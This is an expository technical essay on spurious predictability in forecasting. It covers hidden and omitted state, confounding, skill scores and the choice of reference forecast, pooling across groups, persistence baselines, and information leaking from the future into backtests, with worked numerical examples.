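# Spurious predictability from models that omit hidden state: how biased forecasts arise and how to detect them

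## Hidden state and what a good forecast score can mean

A forecasting model uses a record of the past to estimate something about the future, such as the chance that a pump fails tomorrow or a patient's blood pressure a few seconds from now. People judge such models mainly by a score that measures how far the forecasts were from what happened. Spurious predictability is an apparent ability to forecast that does not support the claim someone makes for it. Statisticians, economists, weather forecasters and machine-learning researchers have all encountered it under various names. Much of it arises because most systems worth forecasting have parts that nobody measures, and a model can forecast such a system well, at least for a while and in familiar conditions, without tracking those parts.

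### State, history and belief

The state of a system is whatever in its present condition determines the probabilities of everything it will do next. In classical physics the state determines the future exactly, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recalls in his notes *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016). When chance is involved, it determines only the probabilities. In both cases, someone who knew the full state would not need the rest of the past to predict the future.

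Usually nobody has a system's full state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes the state, which evolves by its own rules, from an observation, which depends on the state but may reveal only part of it. Hidden state is the part that affects the system's future but that no instrument reads directly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) gives the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot whose sensors might report how fast each joint turns but not its angle. The angles are hidden, but anyone can recover them by adding up the past velocities from a known starting pose.

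The history, meaning everything observed up to the moment of the forecast, can contain useful information that the latest reading lacks. Ara, James and Crutchfield (2015), in *The Elusive Present*, report that for a structured process picked at random, the present observation almost never captures all the dependence between past and future, and the useful information can lie arbitrarily far back.

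More often than in the robot's case, the history does not pin the hidden state down and only makes some possibilities likelier than others. The probabilities of the hidden states given the history are the belief state. (The term implies nothing psychological.) Take a machine that on any day is either sound or strained, and that stays as it is overnight nine times in ten. A sound machine has a fault on 10% of days, a strained one on 50%, and nobody can look inside. Suppose the record so far makes the two conditions equally likely, and today there is a fault. By Bayes' rule the probability that the machine was strained today is

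0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.83.

The machine's condition can change overnight, so the probability that it is strained tomorrow is 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.1 = 0.77, and the probability of a fault tomorrow is 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.1 = 0.41. After a quiet day, the same steps give a fault probability of 0.25. The forecast is higher after a fault because the fault is evidence that the machine was already strained, not because it changed the machine.

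Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, writes the general form of this update and proves that an agent can choose its best actions from the belief alone, without the rest of the history. The belief is also enough for forecasting, because the hidden state fixes the odds of what comes next, so two histories that lead to the same belief about it also lead to the same odds. A summary of the history that loses nothing useful for predicting the future is called a sufficient state, and the belief state is one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) applies this definition to the models behind current language systems, which predict sequences of text fragments called tokens. It defines a belief state as any function of the tokens so far that gives the same value for every expectation about later tokens as the full sequence so far.

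We can also define states without assuming any particular hidden mechanism. Two histories are predictively equivalent if the probabilities of everything that could follow are the same after either one. Matching probabilities for the next step alone are not enough. Each class of equivalent histories is a state. Tosses of a fair coin have only one state, since past tosses don't affect the probabilities of future ones. A lamp that endlessly repeats off, off, on has three states but only two readings. Two of the states share the reading "off", so a model that keeps only the latest reading merges them, an error called state aliasing.

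Shalizi shows that these classes are the smallest sufficient state, meaning that the class can be worked out from any other sufficient summary. The present class and the next observation determine the next class, so a forecaster who keeps track of the class never needs to return to earlier observations. By a theorem of Blackwell and Girshick, the best strategy under any scoring rule needs only a sufficient summary, so we can ask whether a model's state is complete without first choosing a scoring rule.

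Omitted state is hidden state that affects the future but is missing from the model's own state. Dixon imagines an economy with two inflationary regimes, one with strong growth and one with stagnation, and a model that represents both with a single state labelled "Inflation Shock". The model's probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another, but neither better calibration nor a better forecasting step will recover the distinction between the regimes, because combining them into one state has already removed it.

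### What the score measures

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. An 80% forecast contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast contributes −ln 0.8 = 0.22 or −ln 0.2 = 1.61. Lower is better for both. The main practical difference is that a confident miss contributes at most 1 to the Brier score, while its contribution to log loss has no upper limit.

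Both scores are at their best, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability. For the Brier score the algebra is short. If the history gives an event probability *p* and the model forecasts *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

No one with that history can remove the *p*(1 − *p*) part, which is plain chance. The rest is the model's own error.

In the machine example, faults occur on 30% of days, and a forecaster who always answers 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21. One who uses only whether there was a fault the day before gets 0.205, and one who could open the casing and read the machine's true condition on the day itself would get 0.17. Complete knowledge of the hidden state therefore removes only about a fifth of the constant forecast's error. (The share of a simple reference forecast's error that a model removes is its skill.) Because these scores are so close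 together, a score that looks poor can be near the best possible, and a model that tracks much of the state can score about the same as one that tracks none.

The three scores fall in this order because no summary of the history can hold more information about the future than the history itself, a standard result of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Omitting state therefore cannot create predictability. A model that lumps unlike histories together can at best forecast the average of their probabilities, which is too high for some and too low for others, and this increases the (*q* − *p*)² term. If a model that omits state scores better than the full history would allow, the excess comes from something else, such as a leaked outcome or a lucky search through many candidates. Omitting state does bias the forecasts. The model can still have some real skill, which people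 then take as evidence for unrelated claims.

### A driver nobody measures

The cleanest example has three variables. Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Local States*, use it to argue that a link can be false as a statement about causes and still improve a forecast. A hidden quantity H takes a fresh random value at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1. It reaches X after one step and Y after two, and each picks up its own independent noise on the way:

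Xₜ = Hₜ₋₁ + noise

Yₜ = Hₜ₋₂ + noise

X has no effect on Y, but today's X and tomorrow's Y both contain the same value, Hₜ₋₁, so today's X helps predict tomorrow's Y.

Suppose the noise has variance 0.25. Then X and Y each have variance 1.25, and the covariance between today's X and tomorrow's Y is 1, the variance of the H they share. The correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and its square, 0.64, is the share of Y's variance that X explains. The best forecast of the next Y is 0.8 times the current X. This predictability is real and will hold on new data for as long as the system runs undisturbed.

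An intervention means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If someone sets X to 2, the forecasting rule predicts 1.6 for the next Y, but Y still averages 0 because its equation does not include X. If they set X at random, with its usual spread, the rule does worse than always forecasting 0.

| Forecast of the next Y | Mean squared error | Share of Y's variance removed |
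|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 0.8 × X, system undisturbed | 0.45 | 64% |
| The true value of H | 0.25 | 80% |
| 0.8 × X, someone sets X at random | 2.05 | −64% |

H is a confounder, an unobserved factor that influences both the input of a forecast and its outcome. Confounders are common in real systems. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the example of breathing, which drives both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who records only those two can find that one helps to predict the other and infer a causal link between them. The usual test is Granger causality, which checks whether the past of one series reduces the error in predicting another. Elvira stresses that, despite its name, it tests prediction rather than causation.

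Intervening on a predictor can still work when a variable is missing. Elvira also considers a chain in which each quantity drives the next and the middle one is unmeasured. The test again wrongly reports a direct link, this time between the middle quantity's two neighbours, but changing the earlier neighbour does change the later one. Distinguishing this case from the breathing case requires knowledge of the unmeasured variable.

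Chattopadhyay (2014), in *Causality Networks*, describes the same three-variable system and acknowledges that it has no general remedy. He adds, citing earlier work, that hidden common causes in physical systems are unlikely to produce an apparent influence in only one direction, and more often produce one in both. This is only modest reassurance, because the one-way pattern above required only two unequal delays.

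### Three claims that share one score

Someone who reports that X explains 64% of the next Y might mean any of several things, and it pays to give them names.

The forecasting claim is that the model beats a fair reference forecast on new data. For X and Y it is true.

The tracking claim is that the model carries the state of the system. This is also true in the example as it stands, but only in a limited way. Because H starts afresh at every step, earlier readings of X and Y add nothing, and the current X is a sufficient state for the undisturbed system. If H drifts instead, the tracking claim can fail while the forecasting claim still holds. Suppose each value of H is nine tenths of the last plus a new shock, sized to hold the variance at 1. The current X still explains 64% of the variance in the next Y, but older readings now also carry information about H. A Kalman filter (the standard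 method for updating a belief about a hidden quantity in a linear system with Gaussian noise) explains about 70% when it runs over the full record of both series. A model that keeps only the latest X therefore passes any reasonable test of the forecasting claim while dropping part of the state. It explains about six percentage points less than the filter, a gap that nobody would notice without working out the best achievable score.

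The tracking claim therefore needs separate evidence. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes one way to get it, for a model pretrained on the paths of orbiting bodies. The test gives the model many small new datasets, each consistent with the true state, and compares how it extrapolates to inputs outside them with how an oracle given the Newtonian state vector does. A model could forecast orbits very well and still extrapolate quite differently from the oracle.

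The transfer claim is that the forecast still holds after a change of conditions or an intervention. This is false for X and Y even though the current X was already a sufficient state, so neglected data is not the cause. The state is sufficient only for forecasting the system when it is left to itself. Shalizi says the construction is about picking out naturally occurring histories, "not making certain trajectories happen". For a system with inputs, he sketches a stricter version that treats two histories as equivalent only if the system would respond in the same way to every further input. A record of the undisturbed system cannot establish this equivalence. A log of past decisions can't be relied on to establish it either, because whoever set X may have been reacting to H.

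*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a model that forecasts well in one environment and badly in another. The outcome depends on two hidden quantities, and the model receives a noisy reading of each. One of the readings changes sign when the environment changes. A model fitted in the original environment uses both readings and has a low error there, but its error in the new environment is about 18 times as large, however many cases it was fitted on. The error of a predictor restricted to the causal route hardly changes. The figure of 18 is specific to this set-up. A complete reversal of sign is about as severe as a change of conditions gets, and less noise in the training data would have made the ratio larger still. The more general finding is that extra data from the original environment did not help.

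*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes a milder and probably more typical case. Its full model included a collider, a variable that two others both influence, and its causal model left the collider out. The full model did slightly better on new data in which the inputs were related as before, but the causal model did better when those relations changed. The random forest was an exception. With the collider included, it kept a lower error than the other methods, which the paper attributes to two biases that probably happened to cancel. An ordinary held-out test would have picked the full model, which would have been correct for the forecasting claim.

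### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon, whose phase governs both the range of the tides and the peak brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation between them is spurious. It is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well.

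On the structural view, that last point doesn't matter. A link is spurious if it does not correspond to an influence in the system, so X's 64% is spurious. On the predictive view, a proxy that works gives a real forecast, and calling it spurious is a category mistake. Braun and colleagues take the predictive view and have some evidence for it. They let a method choose each variable's inputs by forecast accuracy in Lorenz96, a standard chaotic test system of 40 variables, each with three direct influences. The method kept about eight inputs per variable. Its forecasts stayed accurate as long as those of a model that had the true network, so the extra inputs did no harm. They also point out that in the common-driver example, an algorithm that correctly rejects the link from X to Y discards the information that helps to predict Y.

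The predictive view requires someone to know that the proxy still works, a condition its defenders can pass over too quickly. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) shows how demanding this condition is. In each new setting, its algorithm relearns how to use the features whose meaning shifts, without labelled outcomes, and it does significantly better than a model confined to stable features. But it needs a stable and well-calibrated predictor to learn from, and the paper names this requirement as perhaps the greatest obstacle in practice.

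Much of the machine-learning literature follows neither view strictly. Bell and Wang coded 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers tended to call a correlation spurious when it was irrelevant to the task, failed on unseen data, was not one a human would use, or caused social harm. One of their examples is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. Its developers found that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image. Staff at each hospital place the token slightly differently, so its position indicated the hospital, and therefore how common pneumonia was there. The token does help predict pneumonia in new X-rays from the same three hospitals, but this is not evidence that the model detects signs of disease in the lungs,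 and the token might be useless at a fourth hospital.

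## Choosing the reference forecast

A Brier score means little until someone compares it with what a simple forecast scores on the same cases. Skill puts the comparison into one number:

skill = 1 − (score of the model) / (score of the reference forecast).

The formula works for any measure that is zero for a perfect forecast, such as the Brier score or the mean squared error. A skill of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference, and a negative skill means that it did worse.

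Skill depends on the reference as much as on the model. For the machine that is either sound or strained, the forecaster who uses only the previous day's record scored 0.205. Always answering 30% scored 0.21, so against that reference the forecaster has a skill of 2%. Suppose the reference is instead a forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today. Consecutive days differ 35.6% of the time, so this reference scores 0.356, and the same forecaster has a skill of 42%.

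Skill scores on public leaderboards also depend on the reference forecast. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, measures skill relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle (the same hour yesterday, say). On the smaller version of the benchmark, the top-ranked model, Chronos-2, has a skill of 51.1% for probability forecasts, and repeating the latest value has a skill of −36.9%. If the benchmark used the latest value as its reference instead, Chronos-2's skill would be roughly 64%.

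The top of the scale is also a problem. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, points out that a skill of 1 means knowing the outcome in advance, which nobody can do for a system they observe imperfectly. He would rather measure against the best attainable forecast, but expects nobody will ever know its score. He also shows that skill is biased in small samples. If two forecasters are equally good and their errors are Gaussian, the expected skill of one against the other over *N* cases is −2/(*N* − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 cases and −0.02 for 100. The difference between the two scores has no such bias, so it is worth reporting as well, although it still depends on the reference.

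### Two islands

A reference is often too weak because it applies one average rate to cases whose rates differ. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show this with two imaginary islands where no forecast can beat the local climate. Daily maximum temperatures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of +*a* on the warm island and −*a* on the cold one. To forecast the probability of a temperature above zero each day, Hamill and Juras drew 100 random temperatures from that island's climate and took the share above zero. The draws had nothing to do with that day's weather, so the skill should have been zero, but it rose steadily with *a* when they scored both islands together.

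The reason is easiest to see if the forecaster states the exact probabilities. Let *p* be the chance of a temperature above zero on the warm island. By symmetry the chance on the cold island is 1 − *p*. The expected Brier score is then *p*(1 − *p*) on both. But across the two islands together the event happens on half of all days, so the pooled reference forecast is 50% everywhere, and its Brier score is 0.25. Therefore

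skill = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

When *a* = 0 the islands are alike, *p* is 0.5 and the skill is 0. When *a* = 1, *p* is 0.84 and the skill is 0.47. (With 100 random draws in place of the exact probability it is 0.46.)

Other scores are inflated too. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen day with the event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen day without it, counting ties as half. A day with the event comes from the warm island with probability *p*, and a day without it comes from the cold island with probability *p*, so the forecasts rank the two days correctly with probability *p*². They tie when both days come from the same island, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The area is therefore *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*, whereas a forecast without skill should score 0.5.

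The equitable threat score for yes-or-no forecasts is the number of hits divided by the number of cases where the event was forecast or happened, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both numbers. If each day's forecast is a single random draw from the local climate, the score equals *s*/(2 − *s*), where *s* is the pooled Brier skill above.

| Mean temperature ±*a* | *p* | Pooled Brier skill | Pooled ROC area | Pooled equitable threat score |
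|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

These scores could be considered correct if the reference is the mixed climate of the two islands. In the slides that accompany the paper, Hamill and Juras say that you can calculate scores this way but shouldn't, because people will credit the forecasts with something that really comes from a variable left out of the comparison. Using the mixed climate has some merit if the claim is only that the forecaster can tell a warm place from a cold one, but the pooled score is no evidence that the forecaster can predict the weather.

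They also warn that pooling makes it harder to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Suppose *a* = 2 and a model removes 30% of the error on each island. Its pooled skill is 0.94, compared with 0.91 for forecasting each island's climatology.

The effect is large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 years of January and February precipitation forecasts, all made by one method on a grid of about 32 km covering the conterminous United States. The event was more than 5 mm of precipitation in 24 hours. Pooling all the grid points into one table of hits and misses gave an equitable threat score of 0.415. When they sorted the grid points into six classes by how often that much precipitation falls there, scored each class, and averaged the scores, weighted by class size, they got about 0.28.

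Weighting probably explains some of that gap. In a second version of the islands, the two climates have the same mean and the event is a temperature above 2. Forecasts are useless on one island and correlate at 0.9 with the weather on the other. When the event is about equally rare on both, the combined threat score is 0.19, close to midway between the islands' own scores of 0.00 and 0.42. Making temperatures three times as variable on the island with good forecasts raises the event's frequency there to 26% of days, and that island then supplies more than 98% of the hits. The combined score rises to 0.50, almost the 0.53 of that island alone, although forecasts on the other island are still useless.

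### Scoring within groups

One fix is to keep the pooled total but give each group its own base rate in the reference forecast. For the two islands, the reference then gets the same score as the forecaster, *p*(1 − *p*), so the skill is correctly 0.

This does not fix the weighting, as an example from the slides shows. A forecaster gives a 5% chance of heavy rain at two places, and both stay dry. Heavy rain normally has a 5% chance at the first place and a 25% chance at the second, so the skill is 0 at the first and 1 − 0.05²/0.25² = 0.96 at the second. Adding up the squared errors before dividing gives 1 − 0.005/0.065 = 0.92, because nearly all of the reference's error comes from the second place. The other fix is to compute the skill within each group and then average over groups, weighted by their number of cases, which gives 0.48 here. The same procedure works for the ROC area and the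 threat score.

A third option is to change the event to one that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median, though Hamill and Juras concede that this may no longer be the question people wanted answered. They also recommend first running a pure climate forecast through the scoring code and checking that its skill is zero. This check takes a few minutes and would catch most of the errors described here.

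In medicine, the natural group is often the person. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies that predicted mood or stress from phones and wearable sensors. About 77% of the studies did not compare their model with a personal baseline, which always predicts a person's usual state. In their own test on one group of students, the personal baseline misclassified whether a student was stressed on 29.2% of days, and a model that used the phone's location did so on 29.1%. They propose reporting "user lift", the personal baseline's error minus the model's, for every person, and testing whether its average is above zero. The average was not significantly above zero in any of their six comparisons.

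Nearly nine years later, *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues, 2026) did report both references. Its 242 patients in outpatient therapy rated their negative feelings up to eight times a day for two weeks while wearing a smartwatch. The best model explained 52.0% of the variance in later ratings by the same people. The overall average explained −0.3%, but each person's own average from the earlier ratings explained 51.2%. The model therefore reduced squared error by 52% relative to the overall average and by just under 2% relative to the personal one. Models that had the sensor data but no information about the person explained about 1% of the variance.

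### Small groups and groups nobody has found

Scoring within groups gets difficult when the groups are small. If a group's base rate is calculated from the same *n* cases being scored, the reference is too good because it has been fitted to their outcomes. On average, its Brier score is (*n* − 1)/*n* times that of the true rate. With 10 cases per group, a forecaster who knows the true rates exactly would appear to have a skill of about −11%. If the base rates instead come from 10 separate earlier cases per group, the reference is too poor, and the same forecaster would appear to have a skill of about 9%. Hamill and Juras recommend a long independent record where one exists, and otherwise cross-validation, in which no case is scored against a base rate that includes it.

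In the extreme case each group has a single member. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found this in research on language models. There, people train a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input) to predict, early in an attempt at a maths problem, whether the final answer will be right. Problems differ in difficulty much as the islands differ in climate. Bulut splits the pooled ROC area into two parts:

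pooled area = λ × (area within problems) + (1 − λ) × (area between problems),

where λ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same problem. For the islands at *a* = 1, 27% of the pairs come from the same island. The area within islands is 0.5, the area between them is 0.97, and together they give the 0.84 in the table. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero. The pooled area then contains only the comparison between problems, and however high it is, it can't show that the probe has picked up anything about the attempt itself.

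Bulut tested this on public data with 256 attempts at each problem. A probe on the first four tokens had a pooled area under the ROC curve of 0.849, about the same as an earlier published result, but its area within problems was 0.496, which is chance. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so some information about the attempt did exist, but most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to test.

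With one attempt per problem, the best remaining option is to compare the model with a reference that uses everything known about the problem before the attempt starts. Bulut's reference used features such as the problem's difficulty rating, topic and text length. In his experiment, it had an area under the curve of 0.83, and adding signals from the start of the attempt raised this to 0.85. The uncertainty interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the result doesn't establish a benefit, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

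All of these repairs require knowing what the groups are. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic map on which the east-west coordinate seems to predict where points are dense, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73. Within the map's two subregions, the areas are 0.47 and 0.50. Someone who had not thought to divide the map there would have no reason to doubt the 0.73.

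A case's history can reveal a hidden grouping, which is a kind of hidden state. Even without knowing which island a weather station is on, a few weeks of its temperatures would show which climate it has. So a reference that forecasts each case's own past average can absorb lasting differences between cases even if nobody knows their source, though whether past events also had effects of their own is a separate question. This reference does not help with groupings that cut across cases, such as season or time of day. A practical check is to recompute the skill under every grouping one can name. If the skill doesn't fall, the check rules out only those groupings as its source.

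### The forecast that repeats the last value

The persistence forecast for the next value is the latest value. It has no parameters and is very hard to beat on a series that changes slowly. If successive values have correlation *r*, always forecasting the mean has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the series, and persistence has 2(1 − *r*) times that. Persistence is therefore better whenever *r* is above 0.5. The machine's faults have a correlation of only 0.15 from one day to the next, which is why persistence did so badly there.

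Hourly temperature readings could plausibly have a correlation of *r* = 0.95 between successive values. Persistence, which repeats the latest value, then has 90% less squared error than forecasting the mean. If only the latest value carries information about the next, the best possible forecast moves slightly from the latest value towards the mean, and its error is 90.25% lower than the mean's. A model can therefore explain 90% of the variance by only repeating its input. Measured against persistence, even the best forecast has a skill of only 2.5%.

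For a series that wanders without returning to any fixed level, such as a share price, the mean is an even weaker reference, and it gets weaker as the record gets longer. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) criticises studies of the S&P 500 share index that compare neural networks with one another and never with persistence. We can't judge what a network has learned from its error in index points without knowing the error of a persistence forecast.

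Forecasting papers outside finance also omit simple reference forecasts. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) surveys small models for long-range forecasting and finds that papers almost never report the seasonal naive forecast on the standard benchmarks. When the survey adds the simple references, the results are mixed. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beats every linear model that the survey fitted. But on one hourly benchmark with a 96-step horizon, a model with just 120 parameters has an error of 0.371, compared with 0.512 for the seasonal naive forecast, so it has a real skill of 28% over that reference.

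Persistence can also be the best forecast available. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) predicts how well language models will do on next month's test problems. On a coding benchmark, repeating the previous month's result had the lowest error of the methods tried, averaging 36.6% less error than the historical mean across 1,000 resamples. The best simple forecast varies by dataset. In seven mobile-health datasets, *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* found that the user's last answer was the best simple forecast in four and the user's average in three. It is therefore safest to compute several simple forecasts and compare the model with the best one.

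### Scoring the moments of change

Persistence is wrong only when the value changes, so scoring a model on those changes is a direct way to expose one that only repeats the last value. For example, if a pump is either running or idle and changes state on 20 of 1,000 days, persistence is right on 98% of days. A second forecaster that predicts 10 of the 20 changes and raises 10 false alarms is also right on 98% of days. On the 20 days when the pump changes state, the second forecaster is right on half and persistence on none.

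This check can mislead because it selects days by their outcome. A forecaster who predicts a switch every day is right on all 20 of those days, so a score on those days needs the number of false alarms beside it. It is cleaner to build the rate of switching into the reference forecast, which then gives a 2% chance of a switch every day and has a Brier score of 0.0196. If the second forecaster gives 50% on the 20 alarm days and 1% on the others, the Brier score is 0.0149 and the skill relative to this reference is 24%.

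For a continuous quantity, the equivalent is to score the forecast of the change instead of the level. In the series with *r* = 0.95, the best forecast explains 90% of the variance in the levels but only 2.5% of the variance in the changes. This is often hard to see in a plot of the levels, because a forecast that repeats the last value stays close to the true curve, one step behind. Similarly, driving software trained to imitate human drivers can fail by copying the driver's last action.

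How well a model does against the reference can depend on the period scored. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used a reference model that carries the last observation forward. In autumn 2020, when governments were changing restrictions quickly, most models struggled to beat it for cases. From January to April 2021, most beat it on most targets up to four weeks ahead. A single score over both periods would have hidden the difference. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* found that the combined forecast generally agreed well with the data, but that turning points remained difficult to time. The forecast tended to overshoot the peaks and undershoot the start of each wave.

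The American results were worse. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, the baseline beat many teams' forecasts at most points in time, and all did worst early in the Omicron wave. The Omicron result is partly due to the score, which is measured in cases and grows when cases do. But interval coverage, which does not have this problem, was also poor. For the last forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published, in December 2021, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

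### When a flat forecast is already the best

Neural networks trained on prices often produce a nearly flat forecast at the last observed price. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, argues that this is the correct result of training on squared error, although people tend to treat it as a failure to be fixed with a better architecture or more data. The forecast that minimises squared error is the average of the possible futures given the past. If prices are a martingale, meaning that the expected future price is always the current one, that average is a flat line, and any departure from it increases the expected error.

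A more flexible model can do worse than the flat forecast, which repeats the last price. Suppose the model finds the past window most similar to the present one and forecasts whatever followed it. What followed that window included noise that is independent of the future noise, so the two variances add and the expected squared error is at least twice that of the flat forecast. By contrast, the expected squared error of a model that multiplies the last price by a single fitted coefficient approaches the minimum as the data grow.

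Andreoletti tested this on euro-dollar exchange rates recorded every 30 seconds, using PatchTST, a transformer made for time series. Its average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-coefficient model, and it did worse on 92% of test windows. This is good evidence that flexibility hurts accuracy here, but weaker evidence for the exact mechanism. The experiment is small, with 811 training windows for a network that takes 451 past values as input, and the doubling theorem covers models that reproduce their training data exactly, which Andreoletti does not show PatchTST does. How widely prices will swing can be predictable even when their direction isn't, so Andreoletti suggests modeling the whole range of outcomes.

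Absolute error also makes forecasts collapse, because the best forecast under it is the median. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, study series that are mostly zeros, such as daily sales of a slow-selling item. Whenever the chance of a sale is below one half, the median is zero, so a day with a 1% chance and a day with a 49% chance get the same forecast. They asked 12 large pretrained forecasting models to rank the days in a window by how likely a sale was. They scored each window separately and then averaged the scores, because pooling the windows would have rewarded models for telling busy series from quiet ones. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, no model beat the simple references by more than 0.031. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of six of the models ranked events better than the same model's forecasts in 29 of 30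 comparisons, showing that the collapse had discarded information the models carried.

A flat forecast is a sensible reference for prices but a poor one for electricity demand, so some researchers want a reference that adjusts to each case. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) split each past window and the window that followed it into frequencies, then estimate how much of the later window a linear rule could have explained from the earlier one. The unexplained part gives an estimate of the lowest error a linear forecaster could reach on that case. Across five leading models and several datasets, this estimate typically had a correlation of 0.8 or more with the models' actual errors.

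Using this estimate, they found that difficulty drifts within a single series, so two models tested on different stretches of the same data may not have been tested at the same difficulty. The estimate also shows differences between models with nearly equal average errors. On one benchmark, all five models had a mean squared error of about 0.38. For one variable in that benchmark, a network called TimesNet did better on the hard cases, while a plain linear model did about as well or better on the easy ones.

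The estimate comes close to the best attainable score that Wheatcroft thought unavailable, but it needs the later window, so nobody can compute it until the outcome is known. Models can also score below it. On one electricity dataset at the shortest horizon, the five models had an average error of 0.166, while the estimated minimum was 0.239. Feng and colleagues attribute such cases to models exploiting patterns that are nonlinear or shared across many windows. The estimate is therefore useful for separating easy cases from hard ones, but a model that reaches it may still have considerable room to improve.

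## Checking that no information from the future got in

A model can beat the best simple forecast without any information about the system's present state if information about the outcome has leaked into its data. Even a small leak is enough. In the machine example, a forecaster who always answers 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21. If the leak moves each forecast a tenth of the way towards the actual outcome, to 37% before a fault and 27% before a quiet day, the score falls to 0.17. Someone who could open the casing and read the machine's true condition would get the same score.

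Even a small leak can greatly reduce squared error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a leak as moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome, which leaves (1 − *w*)² of the squared error. A leak that moves the forecast a tenth of the way removes 19% of the squared error, and one that moves it halfway removes 75%. The reduction is largest where the leak-free error was largest, so the same leak helps a poor model more than a good one.

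### Leaks in ordinary time series

Many leaks come from routine steps in preparing data for a backtest. Analysts often rescale a series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate these from the whole record, every rescaled value depends on later ones. Take a price that follows a random walk, so that nothing predicts its changes. If the price halfway through lies below the mean of the whole record, later prices were probably higher, because they are part of that mean. Set the variance of the walk over the full record to 1. Then the change over the second half has variance 1/2, the distance between the halfway price and the overall mean has variance 1/12, and their covariance is 1/8. Across many such series, the distance therefore explains

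(1/8)² / (1/12 × 1/2) = 37.5%

of the variance in the second-half change. The distance from the mean of past prices alone explains none of it. The leak is much weaker at short horizons. With 1,000 daily values, the distance at the halfway point explains only 0.3% of the variance in the next day's change, though even that could look valuable in a market where honest forecasts explain almost nothing.

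Dropping cases that did not last until the end of the record also lets in information from the future. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, give the example of small firms that are more likely than large ones to close after a poor quarter. Suppose half the firms of each size do badly, and 40% of the small ones that do badly then close, while no large ones close. Of 100 small firms, 50 do well and 30 do badly but survive, so 62.5% of the surviving small firms did well, compared with 50% of the large ones. A model fitted to the survivors would forecast better results for small firms, and a backtest on the survivors would confirm it.

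Cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds and tests the model on each after training it on the others. If the analyst assigns days to folds at random, most test days fall between two training days. In the series from the previous section, where successive values have a correlation of 0.95, a model given only the date can estimate a missing day from the days on either side. This explains 95% of the variance, although the date doesn't help forecast the distant future. Any input that drifts slowly can have the same effect, because the training days on either side effectively give the model the hidden state around the test day. Training only on dates before the test period prevents this.

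Training only on earlier dates does not quite keep out future information when outcomes cover several days. Suppose that each day a model forecasts the total of the next 20 daily values, and that these values are independent, so nothing is predictable. The last training case and the first test case, one day apart, share 19 of their 20 days. Their totals have a correlation of 0.95, so a model that carries over the last training outcome explains 90% of the variance in the first test outcome. This forecast would have been impossible at the time, because the training outcome was still 19 days from complete. The advantage is gone after 20 days and averages about 2.5% of the variance over a 250-day test period. If days are assigned to folds at random, however, nearly every test day benefits. Leaving a 20-day gap between the training and test cases removes the leak.

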